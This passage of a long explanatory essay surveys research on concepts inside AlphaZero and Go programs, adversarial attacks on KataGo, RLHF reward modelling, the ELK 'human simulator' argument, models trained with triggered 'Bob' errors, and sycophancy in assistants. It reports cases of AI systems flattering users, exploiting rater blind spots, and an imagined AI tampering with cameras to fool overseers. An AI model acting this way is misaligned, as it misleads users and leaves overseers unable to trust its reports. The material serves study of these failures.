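There were three main controls. A probe on the raw board measures how much of the concept is readable before the network processes the board. A probe on the untrained network measures how much becomes readable merely from spreading the board over many more numbers. A probe for random values tests whether the method can find things that aren't there, and it scored zero everywhere. McGrath and colleagues also repeated the analysis on a second training run with different random starting weights, and the concepts developed in much the same way.

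### How well the concepts could be read

Many of the human concepts became readable with training. The *r*² for Stockfish's overall evaluation was very low early on and began to rise substantially only after about 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards it was above 0.75 after ten layers. Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. It became easier all the way through the network to read whether the opponent could give checkmate if allowed to move next, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search.

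In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe predicted a higher Stockfish evaluation for White than Stockfish gave, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish has separate code that plays out exchanges before it scores a position, so its scoring function can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

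Other concepts were hard to read at any layer, especially those about pawns, such as how many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as a side's bishop. The probing method may be partly responsible, since there are many pawns on the board and the penalty discourages a probe from using many numbers. The scores for threats and material imbalance peaked in early layers of the trained network and then fell, so the network either discarded the information after using it or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. McGrath and colleagues don't count the concepts AlphaZero has, because no particular value of *r*² separates having a concept from lacking it.

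### Piece values first, then openings

McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation, *v*, from a weighted sum of human concepts to see which concepts mattered in that evaluation. The weights at different points in training, together with the moves the network favoured, give a rough timetable of when different concepts mattered.

| Training steps | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 0 | All 20 first moves about equally likely, and no concept helps predict the estimate |
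| 2,000 | Material and space (control of safe squares near the centre) begin to help |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The network learns most of what it will know about the value of pieces |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard openings appear in a burst, and king safety, threats and mobility gain weight from about 32,000 |
| 128,000 | Piece values settle close to the ones beginners learn |
| Up to 1,000,000 | Slow refinement of the openings |

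Moving the king's pawn two squares went from one option among 20 to an established choice within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Four standard replies to it together began with 20% of the probability, as expected if all 20 possible moves were equally likely, and soon had 80%.

Kramnik reached a similar view from the games alone. Before seeing the other results, he looked at 100 games from each of three matches between successive versions of the network. He thought the 16,000-step version had a crude grasp of material, which the 32,000-step version exploited. In his view, the 64,000-step version was better at king safety, and the 128,000-step version was better at judging which attacks would succeed.

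AlphaZero's openings did not develop as human openings did, though. In the version of their paper published in 2022, McGrath and colleagues compare the two using entropy, which measures how evenly choices are spread. Twenty equally likely first moves have an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero started there and fell to an average of 2.86 bits, about as varied as an even choice among seven moves. Human first moves became more varied over time, rising from 0.33 bits in games recorded between 1400 and 1800, when nearly everyone moved the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to an even choice among three or four moves. The comparison is loose because only 135 games survive in the database from the early period, the human record is mostly of fairly strong players, and AlphaZero's training games include deliberate randomness.

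AlphaZero did not always settle on the same openings when it was trained again from scratch. In the Ruy Lopez, a heavily studied opening, Black has two main third moves, one of which is the Berlin defence. Experts now consider them about equally good, though human players had long thought the Berlin slightly worse until Kramnik championed it. Two of four training runs gave the Berlin about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave almost as much to the alternative. So the choice between two good moves depended on the run, even though the broad concepts were stable.

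### Factors without names

To look for concepts beyond those people had chosen in advance, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a layer's activity at each square as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called factors, with no negative weights. They used 36 factors for each of 20 layers, which gave them 720 to interpret.

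Some factors made sense. One in the first layer marked squares that a piece could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away, since each layer can pass information only to neighbouring squares. Another, in the third layer, counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Most factors in later layers had no explanation. Like the unexplained features of a sparse autoencoder, they may be alien features, artefacts of the method, or understandable only in terms of earlier layers.

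Most probe scores stopped rising after about layer 10, which led McGrath and colleagues to conclude that their concepts covered only the earlier part of the network. The later layers were either choosing moves or computing something that wasn't on their list of concepts. Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack, and *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes a similar search in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

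### Does the program use the concepts it represents?

McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation. A probe for king safety might be detecting something that tends to accompany it, and, as with any probe, the network might not use what the probe detects. Testing for causation by changing one concept at a time is difficult in chess because the concepts are interdependent. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, removing the queen also puts the king in check.

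Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, allows a cleaner test. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero-style program on a 9 × 9 board using nine patterns from guides for human players, such as the bridge, two pieces that the opponent can't keep apart. Besides probing for the patterns, they built 100 positions for each one. In the positions for patterns that help a player connect, the program would win only if it played the moves the pattern calls for. By the end of training, it could use all of these patterns to win. But Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the opponent is about to win in every test, so a general habit of blocking would help with all of them.

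The program began passing these tests before the probes could find the patterns in its network. Lovering and colleagues take this to mean that the search discovers a concept first and the network learns it later by being trained to copy the search.

Later, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read off the move that each layer of Leela Chess Zero would choose. In some puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move, often a sacrifice, and the last layers replaced it with a quieter one. Using Stockfish 8's scores, they found that late layers favoured safer positions. They then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This raised the share of puzzles it solved in a general set from 88.6% to 92.4%, and it recovered the right answer in 71.7% of a separate set of puzzles where it had lost it. Steering in random directions had much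 less effect. This is good evidence that something close to a human idea of safety influences the moves, although it comes from one network, and Stockfish's scores are only a stand-in for whatever that network represents.

### Were the concepts bound to appear?

Some of these concepts are so close to the rules of chess that any strong player would probably have something corresponding to them. "In check" is part of the rules, a threat of checkmate is one move away from how the game ends, and the value of a queen follows from how it moves. The chess result is therefore weaker support for Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis than it may seem.

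Chess has a small, closed set of rules that is the same for every learner, and nothing comparable fixes the meaning of an idea like justice. This makes the result hard to extend to other domains, though it is not really an objection to the hypothesis. The two training runs that agreed also used the same design, which processes the board square by square, so their agreement is little evidence of what a very different learner would find.

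### Winning and the concepts used on the way

AlphaZero's terminal goal, winning, came from the rules of the game, which determine the outcome *z*. Nobody had to teach the program what winning is or check that it had understood. King safety and mobility matter to the loss only through *z* and the search, so the findings of McGrath and colleagues are about means to winning.

One sign of this is that training keeps or drops concepts depending on how useful they are. Material imbalance, such as having both bishops, gained a little weight in AlphaZero's evaluation at 32,000 steps and then quickly lost it. In Go, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later favoured new variations. The reward for winning stayed the same throughout training.

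Some cells on a Hex board can't affect the result no matter who fills them, and human guides advise against playing there. At the end of training, the Hex program still did so in about a quarter of the relevant tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program's goal doesn't penalize wasted moves if they don't change who wins. We would expect this from Yudkowsky's fragile-value argument.

A preference for safety usually helps Leela win, but it can also lead the network to miss a win. In 97% of Leela's lost puzzles, the network rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the safer move it chose. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on these positions, it put an average of 93% of its visits on the winning move. Training on them would therefore have rewarded that move, but such positions probably never came up in training, and the preference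 for safety carried over to them.

The rules of a board game determine who won, so an observer can tell that king safety is a means to winning, not the program's goal. A language model's grader often gives no such certainty, so finding a representation of honesty in the model would not show whether honesty was its goal or a means to another goal.

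## 2016 to 2025: strategies new to humans, and how experts learned them

McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts inside AlphaZero, but their probes could only find concepts that people had already defined. Programs trained by self-play might also form concepts that people lack. A single move in a game of Go first made this possibility famous.

### Move 37

On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, AlphaGo played a *shoulder hit* on the fifth line from the edge of the board. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players learn to play this move on the third or fourth line, because on the fifth it normally leaves the opponent too much territory underneath.

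*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including two from people who worked on AlphaGo. David Silver, who led the project, recalls that some Go players thought the move was an operator's mistake, and he credits it with winning the game. Marc Lanctot, who was watching in DeepMind's London office, recalls that a colleague explaining the games to the room stopped and spent some time trying to work out the reason for the move. Neither man is a neutral witness, but Lee was impressed too. According to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, he said after the match that AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more.

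Schut and colleagues' main example of knowledge that only a machine had is Move 37, a shoulder hit. The shoulder hit was an old technique, and only its place on the board was strange, so the move could show either a new concept or an old one used where players had ruled it out.

Something similar happened in poker in 2017, when a program called Libratus beat top professionals, partly by making bets many times larger than the money already in the pot. Noam Brown, who led its development, says in *AI Finds A Way* that strong players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players. Professionals had always known these bets were possible, but they learned from Libratus when to make them and now use them much more.

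### Go professionals after 2016

Professional Go has detailed game records, so researchers can measure how experts responded. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021.

They scored each move's quality with KataGo, an open-source Go program much stronger than any person. KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two moves. The quality score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move led to a 52% chance and the professional's to 49%, the professional's move scored 97.

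To score a game's novelty, they found the first move that produced a sequence missing from all earlier games in the database and subtracted that move's number from 60, because they studied only the first 60 moves. A game with its first new sequence at move 10 scored 50, and one with its first at move 25 scored 35.

The quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty had been slowly falling, as expected when the record of past games keeps growing, and it jumped at about the same time. Shin and colleagues compared novel moves with all others, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. Before the strong programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which left novel moves about 0.09 points behind. Scientific American reported that novel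 moves had come to contribute more to better play than familiar ones, which is true of how much the moves improved but not of how good they were.

Players could have produced these results by memorising the programs' moves, and Shin and colleagues ran several checks for that:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose too.
- Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have left the record by move 21 and nobody could have memorised a reply to every position.
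- Players also replied better just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred sequence, when a memorised line would have stopped helping.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before the change, hardly altered the rise in novelty.

These checks make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't show that the programs caused the improvement. The study compares one period with another, so it can't separate the programs' effect from that of anything else that changed in professional Go after 2016. Shin and colleagues leave it to future research whether the programs raised novelty and whether novelty then raised quality.

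Scoring moves with KataGo also favors players who imitate the programs that professionals now study with, because those programs, like KataGo, learned by self-play. Such players will score better even where two moves are about equally good. Most of the rise is probably real improvement, since KataGo is so much stronger than people, but some of it may be a change of style.

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), splits the period in two. It covers 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, it measures how much lower the player's chance of winning was than if they had played the move chosen by Leela Zero, another strong program. The average loss was 3.5 percentage points.

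The loss barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, but it fell clearly after Leela Zero became public in October 2017 and other open programs and teaching tools followed. Nearly all the improvement was in the first 50 moves. Moves 51 to 140 didn't improve, perhaps because mid-game positions are more complicated and have less in common with one another.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that professionals learned little from watching AlphaGo's moves and a lot from seeing the reasoning behind a program's choices. The public programs displayed the expected replies, a rating for any alternative move, and changes in the estimated chance of winning. But players could also use them to analyze any position as often as they liked, whereas AlphaGo had left only a limited set of games. The players may have needed more examples, with or without explanations. They also had 19 months between AlphaGo's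 match and the release of the public programs to absorb AlphaGo's games.

Some of the professionals were doing military service when the programs came out and couldn't use them, and these players didn't improve. They are the closest thing to a control group in either study, though an imperfect one, since soldiers probably have less time for Go of any kind.

### Searching AlphaZero for concepts that people lack

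The Go studies measured changes in human play, so they can't show what was inside the programs. Schut and colleagues instead searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts, without using human labels, and then tried to teach those concepts to grandmasters.

The researchers first had to choose positions in which AlphaZero was likely to be using an advanced concept. They took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 rating points apart and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. Any concept that explained the difference was probably learned late in training.

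To decide where in the network to look, they fed it 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and counted how many independent directions the activity at each layer covered. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. For the raw boards, the human games covered slightly more, 730 to 728, so a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the difference. However, AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its network might separate positions of that kind more finely even if they contain no new ideas.

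The next step was to find a direction in the network's activity that could explain a plan. Schut and colleagues paired the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with one that it rejected, and dropped pairs that the search had rated about equally. For each remaining pair they looked for a vector *v*, with one number for each number in the layer's activity, that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

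Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the layer's activity at step *t* of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of the rejected one. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected line. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in *v*, and keeping it small sets most entries to zero. The problem is *convex*, so any solution that is best among its neighbours is best overall. As printed, it has a trivial answer, because a vector of zeros meets every constraint. A usable version needs a margin, such as requiring the left side to be larger by at least 1.

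Suppose a layer has only three numbers. At two successive steps they are (3, 1, 2) and (4, 0, 2) in the chosen line, and (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) in the rejected line. The first number is higher in the chosen line at both steps. The second is equal at the first step and lower at the second, and the third is the same in both lines throughout. With a margin of 1, the smallest solution is *v* = (0.5, 0, 0), so the candidate concept is whatever the first number responds to.

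A real layer has up to 16,384 numbers, and many vectors could separate one pair of lines by chance. Schut and colleagues therefore added rejected lines that branched off at later steps, to give each vector more constraints. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that work by preventing something. They tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. Vectors from a set of strategic chess puzzles met the constraints on 92% of new examples at layer 19, and vectors for concepts from the Stockfish program met them on 76%. Adding a good vector to the network's activity made AlphaZero better at puzzles on the same theme.

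### Two filters

Most candidate vectors were not useful. Some represented ideas people already had, and others applied to only one position. The first filter kept only the concepts that could be taught to another learner.

For each candidate, Schut and colleagues collected other positions, which they call *prototypes*, in which the same vector separated the chosen line from the rejected one. The student was an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so that it had learned chess but not the concept. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates.

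They then trained the student to copy the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained on prototypes improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through the examples, a student was as good on the concept as it would have been after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues extracted the main directions of the network's activity on human games (*h*ᵢ) and on AlphaZero's games (*a*ᵢ). They measured how well each set could rebuild the concept vector:

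novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*a*ᵢ‖²

Each term is the error left after choosing the best weights, β or γ. If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.20, the novelty is 0.10. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

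The "human" directions in the novelty score come from AlphaZero's own activity when it processes human games. A high score means that a concept belongs more to the positions AlphaZero reaches than to those grandmasters reach, but a grandmaster may still have had the idea. The first filter also discards any concept that examples can't convey. The study can therefore show that AlphaZero has some unfamiliar concepts that others can learn, but not how much of its knowledge is of that kind or whether some of it is unteachable.

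### The test with four grandmasters

The final judges were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles unaided, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

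The 2023 preprint reports percentages, and the 2025 published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, adds the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
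| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's final score is 44% (7 of 16) in the preprint and 47% (7 of 15) in the published table, which still lists the gain as 6 points.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error can't be below about 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but by much less than the published error implies. A cruder test uses only the ten concepts whose scores changed. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

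The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds at random, but with four puzzles per concept, one round could easily have been harder by chance. They point out that the first round may have primed the players to look for strange, complicated moves. A second group that saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown how much of the gain came from this priming. At least one participant, Kramnik, was already familiar with AlphaZero's style from studying its games for McGrath and colleagues.

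The test counted a move as correct only if it was the one AlphaZero preferred. That is usually a strong move, but a player could lose a point for a different good move. The scoring could also hide learning, since in the last round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The published version calls the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right.

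### New concepts, or new uses of old ones?

The puzzles show more clearly than the scores what the grandmasters were learning. In one, the grandmaster chose White's natural move, bringing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, inviting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the same square the grandmaster chose, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king.

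Players have long known how to provoke a pawn in this way, but one line that can follow is surprising. White gives up the queen, worth 9 points on the scale beginners learn, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and then carries on bringing out pieces. White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but losing if it is still on its original square. The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

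Schut and colleagues argue that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it applies to a given position. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that steer them towards some ideas before they calculate anything. AlphaZero never learned these rules of thumb. It gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switches easily from one side of the board to the other. In another puzzle it prepares to push a pawn in front of its own king, a plan that the grandmaster called "not natural" after seeing how well it worked.

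Some of the difference between AlphaZero's play and human play comes from the reward. AlphaZero got no extra reward for winning quickly, so it sometimes chooses a slow win that a tired person would avoid. It learned by playing itself, so it looks for the best move against a perfect reply, while people may complicate a drawn position hoping the opponent will make a mistake. Such moves can look like the product of an alien concept when the program only has a slightly different objective.

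These could instead be new units of knowledge. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, consists of ordinary attacks, yet players count it as a concept because it is worth recognising as a whole. Under Schut and colleagues' definition, a reusable pattern made of old parts can be a new concept. They also argue that describing a new concept in words will always make it sound like old ones, because people only have words for ideas they already have. The student networks provide some support for this reading, since practising on some of a concept's prototypes helped them with its others.

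The argument about words is hard to test, however, because anyone who fails to say what is new could fall back on it. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear what the bishop puzzle and the king's-pawn puzzle have in common, although both come from one vector. The vector may capture something nobody has a name for, or it may group positions that share only an emphasis on space. Researchers could try to predict AlphaZero's choices in these positions from named human concepts, with the weights fitted to its play. If that worked, the novelty would be in how AlphaZero weighs those concepts.

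The evidence so far better supports the new-use reading. The grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's plans once they saw them, and according to the published paper, the strategies involved were individually known in other contexts. This is good news for anyone who wants to understand such a system, but a list of its concepts would not be enough, because two players can share every concept and still choose different moves if they rank the concepts differently.

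The rankings also seem hard to pass on. One concept involved playing for space while a pawn behind. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before any teaching, but missed its move in a later puzzle, where AlphaZero again put space ahead of winning back material. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, describes a similar reluctance in *AI Finds A Way*. He borrowed some ideas from Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the game without negotiation. He suspects its all-or-nothing opening as Germany would raise his average results, but he doesn't play it because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he could have done well in.

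### Human concepts in a chess transformer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a 2025 conference paper, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger claim about alien concepts. They studied a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested whether six concepts, such as control of the centre, could be read from its activity at four of its 18 layers. They adapted one of their three methods from Schut and colleagues' concept vectors.

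Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15, when guessing would score roughly 50%. Lomasov and colleagues also tried 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places and so makes memorised openings useless. Concept vectors fitted on ordinary chess were 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate on Chess960, depending on the concept. The researchers conclude that networks become more alien as they get better at winning.

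Their experiment doesn't test that conclusion, because it compares layers of one network, not weaker networks with stronger ones. Scores for some concepts also fell in AlphaZero's later layers, perhaps because the network discarded those concepts after using them. Lomasov and colleagues also measured activity at the point where the model produces its judgement of a move, where a late layer may hold little besides that judgement.

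The result isn't evidence about reinforcement learning either. Lomasov and colleagues say the model treats chess as a sequence prediction problem, and they mention no RL in its training, so they give no reason to attribute what happens in its deep layers to reward.

### A concept that looked human and was not

KataGo, the program that judged the professionals' moves, could misjudge whether a ring-shaped group of its own stones was safe from capture, a mistake any amateur could have spotted. Every Go player learns to judge whether groups are safe, and KataGo did this well enough to beat any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat it. This opponent lures KataGo into forming a ring and then surrounds it, while KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before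 the capture. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new attacker that still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, using a larger ring. A Go program they built on a different type of network had the same weakness, so the likely cause is self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter such rings. A probe for group safety, fitted on ordinary games, would probably have scored well on KataGo, because KataGo's concept and the human one agree on nearly every position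 that ordinary games produce.

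## 2017 to 2024: training on human ratings and models that learned to please

The rules of chess determine who won a game, but no such rules determine whether advice or a summary of a court case is good. Developers of language models therefore asked people to judge answers and trained the models on those judgements. This method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), became a standard part of training chat assistants.

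### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes three processes that run at the same time. A program acts, and RL adjusts it to earn as much predicted reward as possible. People compare pairs of short clips of its behaviour and pick the better clip in each pair. A second network, the *reward model*, learns from those picks to predict the reward.

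With a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and developers usually fit the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If raters choose answer A over answer B three times out of four, the fitted gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap depends only on the choices, so a false answer chosen three times out of four gets the same lead as a true one chosen equally often.

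The language model then trains to raise these scores, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the formula for the ideal result of this training, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β*r*). Here *r* is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the training favors higher scores. The odds between any two answers therefore change by a factor of e^(β × the gap in their scores).

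Suppose a prompt contains a false claim, the model agrees with it 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 55% of comparisons. The score gap is only 0.2, but with β = 10 the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 7.4, and the model ends up agreeing 65% of the time. If it had started at 1%, it would end at 7%. A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model, but mainly where the model was already unsure. The formula assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, so real training only approximates it.

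The reward model can also mispredict what raters prefer. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested an open reward model on 160,800 human comparisons released by Anthropic, and the model scored the rejected text higher in 26% of them. On pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label both before and after training on this dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs where the reward model agreed with it both times. Many of the disagreements may therefore come from doubtful labels rather than the reward model's mistakes.

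Other errors come from style. The tests in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) include padding a concise answer with redundant phrases and checking whether its score changes. Its remedy is to add training pairs in which the padded version loses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art reward models still have biases of this kind, including one towards the phrasing of familiar model families.

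### Two goals that fit the same ratings

Wentworth's alignment by default depends on whether a learner explains its ratings by "good" or by "approved by the rater". Only cases where the two differ change the odds between them. Suppose the learner initially favours "good" by 10 to 1, then sees a case where the rater approved of the worse answer. If that rating had a probability of 95% under "approved" and 5% under "good", the odds shift towards "approved" by a factor of 19.

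| Cases where the two goals differ | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 for "good" |
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 for "approved" |
| 2 | 36 to 1 for "approved" |
| 3 | 686 to 1 for "approved" |

The three cases have the same effect among a hundred ratings or a million.

This calculation simplifies training. A network can act on a mixture of both goals, or on something else that raters happened to like, such as length. A prompt on which the two goals differ has no effect if every sampled answer is the same. When both goals earn equal reward, the one that is already stronger can gain further on the other, as in Geodesic's simulations.

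The example still shows why the amount of feedback is a poor guide to what a model has learned from it. A few rating mistakes can outweigh a large head start if they follow a pattern. If raters make mistakes at random, "approved" can't predict those mistakes any better than "good" can, but if they all fall for the same confident tone, "approved" can predict them better.

### The human simulator

The best-known version of this argument comes from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI must have worked this out to predict the video correctly, but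 the people can't tell from the video.

The natural remedy is to ask the AI. Christiano and colleagues suppose that developers add a *reporter*, an extra output that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The developers train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the right answers and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

Two different reporters would get perfect marks in this training. The *direct translator* reports, in human terms, where the predictor places the diamond. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers match in every scene that people understand and differ when the video is misleading, which is when people need the reporter. If a human labeller makes even one mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and the direct translator doesn't, so training favours the simulator. The AI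 that Wentworth imagined keeping mass graves out of the news exploited the same gap between what happens and what people see.

One reply is to install more cameras and use more careful labellers. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but expect it to fail against a system that searches for ever more sophisticated plans. Another reply is that the argument models both the AI and the person as reasoning with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of linked probabilities, when real networks are messier. Christiano and colleagues answer that a sound training method should also work in the simpler case, and they see no reason why messiness would make honesty easier.

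This answer reflects how they work. One person proposes a training method, and another looks for any consistent situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. This kind of argument shows that a method can produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, although most of the proposals explored approaches its researchers had already considered.

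In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted linear probes to the models' activity. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. In another version of the study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, the probes also worked on problems harder than those used to fit them.

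The result is encouraging because a simple probe trained on easy cases behaved like a direct translator on hard ones. But the researchers had added Bob's fixed pattern of errors to a model that already knew the answers, and no training had pushed the model to hide anything. In the vault example, the AI would know things that nobody could label.

Training may also be more likely to produce the human simulator in language models than in the vault's predictor, because pretraining gives language models far more practice at predicting what a person would say next than at reporting what is true.

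### Features that are easy to extract

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether this sort of head start affects what RL teaches. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews. They rewarded positive continuations when the prompt contained a *target* feature and negative ones when it did not. A second network scored the sentiment. A *spurious* feature accompanied the target but did not affect the reward. In one task, each prompt began with a rating, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

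Before training, they measured how easily a probe could learn to detect the target feature and its companion from GPT-2's activity. When the two features always appeared together, the reward was the same whichever one the model used, and models relied more on the target in tasks where it was easier to detect relative to its companion.

Cruz and colleagues also added prompts that contained only the spurious feature, equivalent to the cases in the table above. Where the target was easiest to extract, the models ignored the spurious feature without any of these prompts. In three harder tasks, these prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts.

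These results have caveats. The training never included prompts with the target alone, and in most tasks the models did badly on them no matter how much other evidence they had seen. In the hardest task, some models seem to have learned to always write negative text. Cruz and colleagues used only GPT-2, tested one pair of features at a time, and left out runs that failed to learn the basic task.

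Later work has mostly added conditions to the finding. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) follows models through RL on math problems with checkable answers. It measures reliance on spurious features by how much accuracy drops on an altered version of the test, and in one series of models that drop shrank from 39% to about 17%. This fits what Cruz and colleagues found about evidence, since a model that takes a misleading shortcut loses reward whenever a program checks the answer, but under human ratings it loses reward only if the rater notices the shortcut.

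*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite rule, that a model picks up the unintended feature to which it assigned the lowest probability, because improbable text produces the largest updates. The rule concerns training on example answers, where the developer supplies the text. RL can hardly reinforce behaviour that the model almost never produces, so extractability seems the better guide for RL, though none of these studies compared the two rules directly. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), a comparison of training methods, also found that RL changed a model's features gradually and added relatively few new ones.

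### Sycophancy in five assistants

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* when it seeks approval in ways nobody wants, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of them trained with human feedback. All five were sycophantic in four kinds of task:

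- They gave warmer feedback on a poem, argument or solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
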